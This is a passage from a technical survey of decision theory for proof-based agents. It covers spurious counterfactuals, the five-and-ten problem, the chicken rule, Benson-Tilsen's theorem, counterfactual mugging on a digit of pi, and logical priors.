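A conditional of this kind caused Soares and Fallenstein's procedure to wrongly identify Med as the best action for a program that always returns Low. They point out that this can happen whenever PA can rule out one of the actions.

The error does not arise when the procedure evaluates itself, for the same reason as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If PA proved that the procedure does not take some action, the procedure would take an action that provably yields the best outcome, and it would get that outcome if PA proves only truths. Soares and Fallenstein still find the failure on other programs troubling, and they think it is not obvious that logical implication is the right way to express these counterfactuals.

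Slepnev's first agent, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, has similar protection. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for conditionals of the form "if the agent takes this action, the utility is u", then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. Taking the action makes the first part of that conditional true, so if PA proves only truths, the agent must get the stated utility. If the agent found a short proof that it avoids some action, it would soon find a proof that this action yields an enormous utility, and it would take the action.

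This works only if the length limit is high enough to allow the relevant proofs. Slepnev later criticized the limit in his own design as an arbitrary constant that the universe program does not determine. An agent that drops the limit and accepts the first conditional it finds for each action might find a spurious one that assigns a low utility to a good action, and stop before it reaches conditionals with higher utilities.

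A conditional that undervalues an action can also become true because it leads the agent to avoid that action. One reader of Slepnev's post imagined a universe where action 1 yields 1,000 and any other action yields 5. Suppose a subroutine outputs the advice that the agent will get 1 if it takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, so rewarding the subroutine for true advice would not fix the problem.

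### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example has two actions, five and ten. U() returns 5 if the agent takes five and 10 if it takes ten. PA proves both facts from the code of U(), without using the code of A(). An agent that compares the two payoffs should take ten, yet it may prove that it takes five.

Benson-Tilsen sets out the derivation in nine lines. The agent keeps the first conditional it finds for each action. □φ means that PA proves φ. The two lines marked with an asterisk require the agent to know the order in which it searches.

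1. PA proves A() = five → U() = 5, from the code of U().
2. PA proves □(A() = five → U() = 5), because whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof and credits five with 5.
4. PA proves □(A() = five) → □(A() = five), which is trivial.
5. PA proves □(A() = five) → □(A() ≠ ten), because the agent takes only one action.
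6. PA proves □(A() = five) → □(A() = ten → U() = 0), because a conditional with a refutable first part is provable whatever its second part.
7. (*) PA proves that if □(A() = five), the agent finds the proof of A() = ten → U() = 0 and credits ten with 0.
8. PA proves □(A() = five) → A() = five, because the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes five.
9. PA proves A() = five, by Löb's theorem.

If PA proves only truths, the agent takes five and receives 5. It has made no logical error, and the conditional that led it to reject ten is true because it did not take ten.

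Both marked lines infer from "a proof exists" that "the agent finds that proof and uses it". This inference is not always valid. If it were, the same argument with the two actions exchanged would show that the agent takes ten, and PA would be inconsistent. Line 7 requires the agent to know that if PA proves A() = ten → U() = 0, its search reaches that proof before any proof that assigns ten a different utility. An agent meets this condition if it tests the value 0 first for ten and knows that it does. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for a proof-searching agent.

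Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. A maximizer has to assign a utility to the action it does not take, so it reasons from a false supposition. A satisficer looks only for an action that provably yields at least some fixed amount, such as 7. Because it takes that action, the conditional it acts on has a true antecedent, so in this universe it can only end up with ten. But somebody has to choose the threshold. With a threshold of 4, the satisficer could take five without making a mistake by its own standard.

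Fallenstein also considers an agent between the two, a "meliorizer", which abandons its fallback action only if it proves that another action does better. Suppose the fallback is ten. The agent may prove that five yields 5 and that ten yields 1, switch to five, and thereby make the claim about ten true. A meliorizer doesn't search for the best action, but it can still have this problem because it compares its choice with an action it rejects.

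### A valid proof that misleads

Line 7 does not require a designer to choose an unlucky search order. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev built an agent that fails because another program chooses its proofs. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and others had asked for a formal example.

In Slepnev's universe, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks a proof it receives as input, then follows a rule that looks cautious. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a is best, meaning that a yields u and not taking a yields at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise it works out the problem for itself.

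No proof is long enough to contain a full description of itself, so Slepnev has a program Q() generate the proof, and the statements refer to Q() instead. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1 it gets at most 5". Q() goes through all possible proofs, looking only for a proof of X, and passes it to the agent if it finds one.

Suppose X is provable. Then Q() finds the proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the universe returns 5. The first half of X is true because the agent gets 5. The second half, which is about other actions, is vacuously true because the agent takes action 1. This reasoning can be carried out in PA from the code of the three programs, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q() therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

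Q() ignores every proof except a proof of X, even the easy proof that action 2 yields 10. Because of this selectiveness, PA can prove that if a proof of X exists, the agent will act on it. Knowledge of the search order serves the same purpose in the five-and-ten derivation. An agent that gets its mathematics from a subroutine therefore needs more than valid proofs from it.

Slepnev added that a designer could build a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is better must cover that computation, so it becomes long, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it and stays about as short as before. To save time, a designer might make the search begin with actions likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless but might produce an agent that takes action 1. If the long computation ended in a payment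 of 0, the same agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof, and the good result would make the fault hard to notice.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy makes the agent respond to any proof about what it will not do. He arrived at it in April 2011, and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) combines it with a halting oracle, which here tells the agent whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent then has three steps:

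1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a number u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, and Slepnev calls following it "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves A() = ten → U() = 10 from the code of U(). Suppose it also proved A() = ten → U() = 0. U() cannot return both numbers, so PA would prove A() ≠ ten. The agent would then return ten in step 1, and PA would have proved a false sentence. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, this cannot happen. PA then proves only the correct conditionals, and the agent takes ten without ever using the chicken rule.

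The rule also makes the Löb derivation fail at line 8. A proof that the agent takes five gives a proof that it does not take ten, and under the rule the agent responds to such a proof by taking ten.

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The agent may also take a second box containing $1,000. The same argument shows that the agent takes only the closed box and gets the million. The argument also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Slepnev had no good solution for games between agents that run different algorithms.

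The argument works only if the formal system is sound, not merely consistent. Slepnev at first wrote that a violation would make the system inconsistent, but corrected this after readers objected. A derivation in the comments shows why the difference matters. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent if PA is. Suppose the agent uses T instead of PA, and step 1 checks ten before five.

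T proves that T is inconsistent, and hence that T proves every sentence, including A() ≠ ten. T therefore proves that the agent returns ten in step 1, so it proves both A() = ten and A() ≠ five. Because T is in fact consistent, it does not also prove A() ≠ ten. The agent therefore moves on to five, finds that T proves A() ≠ five, and returns five, regardless of the two actions' utilities.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) compares the chicken rule with the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. That proof constructs a program that runs the supposed decider on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. An agent with the chicken rule likewise does the opposite of whatever PA proves about its action, so PA cannot predict the action if PA is sound. PA can still prove predictions that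 are conditional on the action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cannot prove A() = C, but it can prove that if the agent cooperates then its opponent does too, and the agent needs only that conditional to cooperate.

Nesov also gave a version without an oracle. Suppose a designer knows a length L within which PA proves the correct conditional for every action. Before deciding, the agent searches all proofs of length up to slightly more than 2L, and if it finds a proof that it avoids some action, it takes that action. If a spurious conditional had a proof no longer than L, combining it with the correct one would prove, within the search limit, that the agent avoids the action. The agent would find that proof and take the action, contradicting the proof. The agent therefore finds the correct conditionals before any spurious ones.

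The designer has to know L, which takes away some of the appeal of an agent that works in unfamiliar universes. The commenter endoself pointed out that the length of the protected search is part of the agent's program, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L too. Nesov accepted that this was possible in general, but it does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the proofs of the correct conditionals do not mention the agent's code.

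Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested other ways to exclude spurious conditionals. One was to reject "if P then Q" when PA has a shorter proof of "not P" or of Q than of the conditional. Slepnev answered that he could defeat such a test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and Sam Eisenstat later found counterexamples to a related proposal about proof length. Readers also suggested giving the agent a very small chance of acting at random, so that PA could not rule out any action. Slepnev replied that all copies of the agent would then have to make correlated random choices, which is unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each copy randomized separately, a random defection by one would leave the other cooperating, and the agent would again be reasoning as if its copy's action were fixed.

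### When the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen asked exactly when an agent that knows its search order goes wrong. The agent has a finite list of actions and, for each action a, a list of possible utilities in the order it will test them. It uses the oracle to find the first utility u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u, and records that u for a. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

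Here u(a) is the utility that action a really yields, and f(a) is the first utility the agent tests for a. The agent always records one of these two values. If PA proves a conditional that gives any wrong utility for a, that conditional and the correct one can both hold only if the agent doesn't take a, so PA proves A() ≠ a. It then proves every conditional about a, including the one with f(a), and the agent records f(a) because it tests that value first. The rest of the search order doesn't affect the choice.

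An action b dominates an action a if u(b) and f(b) are both higher than f(a), with ties settled as above. If b dominates a, then PA proves A() ≠ a. Suppose A() ≠ a is provable. Then the agent records f(a) for a and either u(b) or f(b) for b. Both possible values for b are higher than f(a), so the agent does not take a. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ a.

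By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent takes the one action that dominates every action with higher true utility and is not dominated by any action with lower true utility.

In the five-and-ten problem, this means that the agent takes five if the first utility it tests for ten is lower than 5 and also lower than the first utility it tests for five. Otherwise, ties aside, it takes ten. Three search orders show how the choice depends on the values tested first:

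| First utility tested for five | First utility tested for ten | Action taken | Utility received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | ten | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | ten | 10 |

The top row is the order assumed in the Löb derivation. With 3 and 4, the agent takes the right action, but one of its reasons is spurious. Ten dominates five, so PA proves that the agent does not take five, and the agent assigns five a value of 3 instead of 5. In the bottom row, the agent starts with the highest possible utility for both actions, and five cannot dominate ten because its true value of 5 is lower than 10.

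Starting each list with a utility higher than any the universe returns has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA refuted some action, the agent would assign that action the impossible utility and take an action that had been assigned it. PA would then have proved a false statement, that the action taken yields this utility. So if PA is sound, it refutes none of the actions.

By a corollary, no other order is safe in general. An agent given only the list of actions and the set of possible utilities is sure to get the best available result only if the first utility it tests for every action is at least as high as every possible utility. For example, suppose the possible utilities run from 0 to 100 and the lowest first-tested value is 50, for action a. Another action b might yield 60 while a yields 100. Then b dominates a, because 60 is more than 50 and the first value tested for b is at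 least 50. The agent therefore rejects a, even though a yields more.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a halting oracle and reasons by deduction alone. It also assumes that the universe is transparent, which means that PA proves the correct conditional for every action, and that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides. Benson-Tilsen claims the result only for this class of simple agents, and it does not show that every proof-based agent needs the chicken rule. An agent that does not know its search order may be unable to complete the Löb argument. The guarantee concerns agents that must cope with any payoffs, and a designer who knows the payoffs in advance can choose another order that works, such as 3 and 4 above.

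If the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could avoid reasoning about itself by working out what U() would return with some other program in its place, such as one that always takes ten. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would give correct answers. But the model is meant for studying agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction, and an agent that replaces itself with another program must already know where its copies are.

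*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) describes a simple agent that has no separate chicken step. The agent considers its actions in order and takes the first one that PA proves gives the best outcome. The post translates the agent and its universe into formulas of provability logic. An algorithm can determine which of these formulas are true, so an ordinary computer can predict what the agent does, although the agent itself needs an oracle.

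### What the rule costs

The chicken rule protects the agent by keeping it from knowing something true. Benson-Tilsen calls this strategy unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He regards his theorem as some small evidence that agents which know every consequence of their beliefs cannot avoid such sabotage. If so, it may be better to study agents that do not know all those consequences, as research on logical uncertainty does.

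The rule also protects the agent only from proofs in one formal system. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to select just before it decides, and at no other time. Someone with access to its brain scans can then show that it will select 5. An agent that accepted such evidence as certain would again have to evaluate an action it knew it would not take, even though there was no proof in PA about its choice.

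Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a UDT agent that could edit its own source code would delete the rule. The agent's good choices depend on the rule, because it prevents PA from proving the bad conditionals. But if PA is sound, the rule never takes effect, so it may look like dead code.

Slepnev's agent has to compare the utilities it finds. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general, since no program can always tell which of two real numbers is larger.

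A more serious difficulty arises when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, because a spurious counterfactual then becomes a conditional probability given an event of probability zero. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. In the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The agent can then divide by that probability, but conditioning on an event of almost zero probability causes other problems.

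Even with an oracle and a sound theory, the rule can mislead the agent about an action. PA never proves that this agent avoids a given action, so each action occurs in some model of PA. But in a model where the agent takes an action that it does not really take, it may do so because of step 1, which means that the model contains a "proof" that the agent avoids the action. As with the false proofs of inconsistency described earlier, no ordinary number codes this proof.

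A universe can exploit this. Let five always pay 5, and let ten pay 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take ten, in which case ten pays 0. A program that simply returns ten gets 10, because a sound PA does not prove that it avoids ten. The agent with the chicken rule takes five, and Löb's theorem again explains why:

1. Suppose PA proves A() = ten → U() = 0.
2. If the agent reaches the comparison, it credits ten with 0 and five with 5, so it takes five.
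3. The agent can therefore take ten only through the chicken rule, which requires a proof that it does not take ten.
4. Given such a proof, the universe pays 0 for ten, so A() = ten → U() = 0 is true.
5. PA can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves A() = ten → U() = 0.

PA also proves that five yields 5, so the agent takes five. The agent has exactly one provable utility for each action and no sign that anything is wrong. This does not contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorem, because PA cannot prove that ten yields 10, so the universe is not transparent. But it does show that removing the explosion does not guarantee that the remaining conditional is the right one. The same difficulty arises in a later problem called Troll Bridge.

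### Provable implication as a counterfactual

Causal reasoning offers an independent standard for what a counterfactual should do. In Judea Pearl's theory, a system of equations determines the value of each variable from the values of others. To suppose that X has the value x, one replaces the equation for X by X = x and solves the system again. Galles and Pearl (1998) gave three axioms for counterfactuals of this kind:

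- Effectiveness: after one sets X to x, X has the value x.
- Composition: if setting X to x already gives W the value w, then setting W to w as well makes no difference to any other variable Y.
- Reversibility: if setting X and W to x and w gives Y the value y, and setting X and Y to x and y gives W the value w, then setting X to x alone gives Y the value y.

One can test Slepnev's conditionals by reading "if x were true, y would be true" as □(x → y), where x and y are sentences of arithmetic. Effectiveness becomes □(x → x), which always holds. Composition also holds, because if PA proves x → w, then PA can derive w from x, so it proves (x and w) → y exactly when it proves x → y.

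Reversibility can fail. Let x be 1 + 1 = 2, let y be Con(PA), and let w be the sentence "PA does not prove 0 = 1". Because y and w are equivalent, PA proves both premises of the axiom, that x and w imply y and that x and y imply w. But PA does not prove the conclusion, x → y, since it would then prove its own consistency. When both premises hold, the conclusion holds exactly when PA proves that x implies at least one of y and w.

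This failure may not be a defect. Two variables in a causal loop can keep each other on or keep each other off, and setting a third variable may not determine which happens. Galles and Pearl exclude such cases by assuming that their equations always have exactly one solution, but nothing in arithmetic guarantees the same for what PA can prove.

The axioms also do not rule out spurious counterfactuals. If PA refutes x, it proves x → y for every y, so all three axioms hold trivially. Pearl's method gives each variable exactly one value after an intervention, whereas provable implication may assign U() no value or every value. If it assigns no value, Slepnev's agent gives up at step 2. The chicken rule prevents it from assigning every value for the agent's own actions.

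## Betting on a digit of pi that is already determined

The chicken rule keeps PA from refuting an agent's possible actions, but not from refuting false values for a digit of pi, since PA proves the correct value regardless of what the agent does. Some decision problems still require the agent, or someone predicting it, to suppose that such a digit is different. The standard example is counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin.

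### The version with a random coin

In the original game, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks for $100 on one side of a fair coin, and on the other side it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100. Counted as a gain or loss on what the agent already has, a policy of paying is worth, before the toss,

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

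Nesov ruled out several easy ways to justify paying. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it cannot sign a contract beforehand that would cost it $1,000 if it refused. The offer will never be repeated. The coin is also deterministic, and even in a universe with many quantum branches it lands the same way in nearly all of them, so almost no other version of the agent collects the money. According to the LessWrong wiki, people generally agree that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so. People disagree about whether an agent that never had the chance to commit should pay.

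One reader defended paying by imagining that Omega says it would have given the agent $10,000, but it simulated the agent and saw that the agent would refuse to pay. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays. Another reader replied that in the actual story the coin has already landed, so the two cases are no longer equally likely.

Readers also invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. No-mega matters even after Omega has appeared, because an updateless agent chooses using its prior over which predictors it might meet.

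### The version with a logical coin

Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi later that year, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin is called a logical coin.

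Most people who have not calculated a distant digit of pi give each of its ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. Yuan notes that they do so even though nobody has proved that pi is normal, a property that would make every digit appear equally often in the long run. Five of the ten values are even, so even and odd are equally likely and paying is again worth $4,950.

This figure assumes that Omega did not pick the digit to suit itself. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the 0.5 in the original problem to Omega's statement that it tossed a fair coin, but no toss supports the 0.5 for a digit. A reader of Nesov's second post pointed out that Omega could look up the digit first and use the game to reliably extract money. Nesov answered that Omega decides to run the game without regard to the result. Another reader proposed that Omega toss a coin to decide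 which parity triggers the request. That would remove the suspicion but bring back an ordinary random coin. The agent could then pay for the sake of the case where the coin landed differently and the digit stayed the same.

### Weak and strong reasoners

Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) compares two agents that face this offer. The "stupid" agent cannot compute the digit, and it should pay. The "smart" agent finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, and it should refuse. But if the stupid agent has to write the smart one, it will write an agent that pays. So a smart agent that refuses acts against its author's wishes, and Slepnev calls it reflectively inconsistent in some sense.

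A year earlier he had set out the argument behind this in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), building on a problem of Wei Dai's:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor program.
3. Suppose an agent that cannot compute the digit writes a program P to face Omega. P will have all the computing power it needs, and the agent gets the resulting utility.
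4. The agent has to settle only one thing about P, which is whether P pays if Omega asks.
5. Choosing that P pays is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An agent that assigns probabilities to digits of pi will accept this bet, so P should pay even after it has proved that the digit is even.

Nesov objected to a version of step 4, arguing that the agent could write P to calculate the digit and act on the result, much as a policy can respond to an observation the agent has not yet made. Another reader replied that Omega makes its request only when the digit has the right parity, so P can infer the parity from the request and calculating the digit adds nothing to the choice. Slepnev at first thought Nesov's objection refuted his argument, then decided it did not.

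If the argument is right, an agent has to keep acting on its original uncertainty about mathematics, no matter how much it later learns. Slepnev found this startling because it could mean accepting bargains that help copies of the agent in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

Scott Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why this is harder than ignoring the result of a coin toss. In the usual models of UDT, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from observation. It can choose a complete policy at the beginning, and its later selves can follow that policy without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics over time cannot choose such a policy, because its early self is too weak to plan for every theorem. The early self must instead choose a program that it does not fully understand and that will be more powerful than itself, and rely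 on that program to keep serving the original aim.

The agent could avoid the conflict by never calculating anything its author did not know, but it would then give up winnings that calculation makes possible. Suppose someone offers it a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the agent treats odd and even as equally likely, always accepting and always declining are both worth $0 on average. If it calculates the digit and accepts only when it is odd, it wins $100 half the time and never loses, so this policy is worth $50 on average before the calculation. The weak author would also want its successor to calculate the digit before betting.

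Slepnev therefore wanted a decision theory that does two things:

- It pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.
- It calculates the digit if someone offers a plain bet on it.

He suggested that such an agent would need a "logical prior", perhaps a probability distribution over theories that its creators did not yet know to be inconsistent.

### What the agent's calculation shows

Omega's prediction can require reasoning from an inconsistent theory. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid had it been even. Adding "the digit is even" to PA gives an inconsistent theory, which proves both that the agent pays and that it refuses. If the digit is even, Omega can simply ask the agent, but an agent that wants to know what paying would have earned must suppose that the digit is odd, which creates the same problem. A random coin avoids this problem because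 Omega can run the agent's program on the input "heads" or "tails" without contradiction.

The commenter jacobt objected to Slepnev's 2012 post. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so there seems to be no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even. Slepnev conceded that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

Nesov's second post grew out of a September 2009 exchange on LessWrong that had already addressed this point. One participant argued that an agent wins either way if it calculates the digit and acts on the result. Restated in terms of even and odd digits, the argument is that if the digit is even, the agent finds this out, refuses to pay, and keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent, the simulated agent calculates that the digit is odd and pays, and Omega hands over $10,000. Nesov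 replied that Omega instead computes what the agent would do if the digit were even, in which case the agent would find an even digit and refuse.

The two sides were assuming different things about the simulated agent's calculation. The participant took it to show the real digit, and Nesov took it to show the supposed one. The payoffs differ only when the digit is odd:

| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd, simulated agent finds the supposed digit | Digit is odd, simulated agent finds the real digit |
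|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

If the simulated agent finds the supposed digit, calculating first is worth nothing and always paying is worth $4,950. If it finds the real digit, calculating first is worth $5,000, which is $50 better than always paying. Both arguments are valid, and the agent can't choose between them without knowing how Omega makes its prediction.

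Nesov described a procedure for running the agent as if the digit were different. Suppose the agent's code contains a subroutine Pi(n) that computes the nth digit of pi, and the agent pays only if Pi(n) is odd. The 10,001st digit is 5. To find out what the agent would do if that digit were even, Omega replaces the test "Pi(n) is odd" with "false" and runs the edited program, which does not pay. The edited program contains no contradiction, but it is a different program from the original.

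However, Omega has to know where to intervene in the calculation, which might be written in obscure code with no separate line for the digit. Nesov held that the meaning of the question determines the right part of the program. Dai replied that "there is no objective answer" to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Omega's verdict would depend on how Omega itself was programmed, and an agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to get the verdict it wanted. Dai concluded that if a decision theory has to handle problems like this one, no algorithm is reflectively consistent.

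He also found a way to justify paying without supposing that mathematics could be different. An agent in Nesov's version can't tell whether it is the original program or the edited one. When it calculates that the digit is even, the digit may be even, or it may be odd and the agent is running inside Omega's prediction. Paying costs $100 in the first case and earns $10,000 in the second. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own code, but it can still believe that the digit has only one possible value.

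Omega could instead predict what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. Dai pointed out that this question does have an objective answer, which anyone can find by running the agent on that input. Chris Leong used the same reading in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) to make the problem well defined. This reading removes the inconsistent theory but doesn't change the agent's own calculation of the digit. An agent strong enough to check the digit can notice that what it was told is false, infer that it is in a prediction, and pay there at no real cost. This is the $5,000 policy in the table. The two readings give the same result only for an agent that cannot check the digit.

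### Wei Dai's bargaining problem

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) has no predictor. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega looks at the millionth digit of pi and gives one of them control of a universe:

| Millionth digit | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
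| Even | Staple maximizer | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

The paperclip maximizer has checked the digit, and it is odd. The staple maximizer now asks for control of the universe. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control would hand it over to the other. That deal offered the paperclip maximizer an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10.

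Dai applied the question to two people negotiating the goals of an AI they are building together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, while they don't know many relevant logical facts, or let the AI bargain on their behalf when it knows more. The staple maximizer's reasoning suggests a third option, bargaining as if they knew even less than they do.

When Slepnev conceded that the mugging was hard to state, Dai pointed out that his own problem did not have this difficulty. What the staple maximizer would have done with an even digit matters to the solution, but one can describe the problem without knowing it.

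Nesov first said that the paperclip maximizer should keep everything, because both agents know the digit and should coordinate using that knowledge, and the staple maximizer has nothing to offer. Dai asked what the paperclip maximizer should do if it heard about the arrangement before it could compute the digit and could change its own decision theory. It would apparently turn itself into an agent that gives up control. Nesov then noticed that learning the digit seems to make the problem worse for the learner, because the chance of 10^20 disappears whatever the digit is. After changing his mind several times, he wrote that he no longer knew the right answer, and Dai said he was in a similar state.

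### The case for paying

The main argument is that an agent that refuses is unstable, because its earlier self would pay to replace it if given the chance. The argument applies to any fact that an agent can bet on now and will know later, not just to digits of pi.

Not knowing a digit of pi is also hard to distinguish from not knowing an empirical fact. One of Slepnev's readers imagined an empirical fact written down inside a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact is then much the same as not knowing the answer. Leong adds that in a deterministic universe the coin could not have landed differently either. He grants, however, that someone who doesn't know how the coin landed can describe two consistent worlds, whereas one of the two worlds for the digit contains a contradiction.

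Leong also changed the game so that Omega asks for $100 whatever the digit is, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if told the opposite parity. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 in either case, and one that never pays gets nothing. Leong concludes that an agent should care about more than the case it is in. Abram Demski replied that an agent could pay in this game and still refuse in the original, because here the policy of paying does better even in the agent's own case. His reply seems right. The example supports choosing by policy in general, but does not show that an agent should accept a certain loss for the sake of an impossible world.

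Demski preferred a card game that Garrabrant had devised. Alice gets a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who knows her strategy. Bob then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer every high card and she loses $1 on each, an average of $0.50. If she never shows a card, she always loses $0.25. Hiding a low card therefore costs her $0.25, and she benefits from that strategy only when her card is high. Demski suggested dealing the cards with a pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict, which makes the card a logical coin. Nobody has to say what the generator would have produced if mathematics were different, because Bob responds only to Alice's strategy. The example is a good argument for paying when the agent cannot compute the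 coin, but it is less relevant to an agent that finds the coin obvious.

### The case for refusing

An agent that pays after computing the digit loses $100 and gains nothing in any possible world. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post, Nesov gave a reason to treat this differently from a coin toss. In UDT, an agent normally learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of worlds, and the value of each policy over the whole collection stays the same. When the agent makes a mathematical discovery, it learns which worlds are in the collection, so the value of every policy changes. Nesov did not know how to balance the valuations from before and after the discovery, but he thought the answer to this puzzle seemed to be "don't pay up". A defender of paying can accept the distinction and still point out that the agent, before computing the digit, would write a program that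 ignores it.

It is also unclear how much ignorance the agent should pretend to have. Dai asked whether the staple maximizer could appeal to a deal that the two agents would have made before they knew the first digit of pi, or before they knew that 1 + 1 = 2. One reader proposed stopping at what the agent's programmers knew when they wrote it. This gives a definite answer, but then two agents with the same abilities and evidence should respond differently to Omega if one had a programmer who was better at arithmetic.

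Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, raises another objection in *Doubts about Updatelessness*. Appel considers agents whose probabilities come from a market of many small programs that bet on mathematical statements. Some programs calculate digits of pi by well-known methods, and others use encrypted or roundabout methods that Omega would not recognize. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega edits every calculation it can find to show an even digit. An agent that relies mostly on hidden calculations still believes the digit is odd, so it pays inside the prediction and earns the reward. An agent that relies on recognizable ones believes the digit is even, so it refuses to pay and earns nothing. Omega treats the two agents differently because of how they do arithmetic, even though they follow the same policy. Appel considers this test unfair and compares it to judging people by what they would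 do if someone had altered their beliefs to make them expect the moon to crash into the Earth.

Appel also argues that the demand for stability is weaker than it looks, and gives an example with two random bits. The first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second matches it 75% of the time. In a mugging on the second bit, Omega asks the agent for $1 if the bit is 0, and gives it $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid on a 0. Paying regardless of the first bit is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent instead looks at the first bit and agrees to pay only when it is 1, it expects 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 in that case and nothing otherwise, an average of about $0.63. Looking is therefore better if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it supposes a different second bit. If Omega changes the first bit too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

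Appel therefore thinks the best policy is to learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed and to be updateless only about the rest. An agent following this policy would pay in a bet on a digit of pi only if Omega's supposition extended to the agent's own calculation of that digit. The agent would still need to know what else in mathematics Omega had changed.

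## A probability distribution over theories that may be inconsistent

Slepnev had asked for an agent that pays in the mugging on a digit of pi and still calculates the digit when offered a plain bet on it. At a September 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he and Paul Christiano found a construction that seemed to do both. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes it, along with two attempts that failed.

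The agent is meant to keep its makers' uncertainty about logical facts. Makers who have not computed the billionth digit of pi can write down two theories, PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd", without knowing which one is inconsistent. A logical prior gives each theory a weight, and the agent keeps using those weights even after it becomes able to find the contradiction. Building such a prior requires deciding how much weight each theory gets and what to treat as following from an inconsistent theory, since such a theory proves every statement.

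### Adding axioms one at a time

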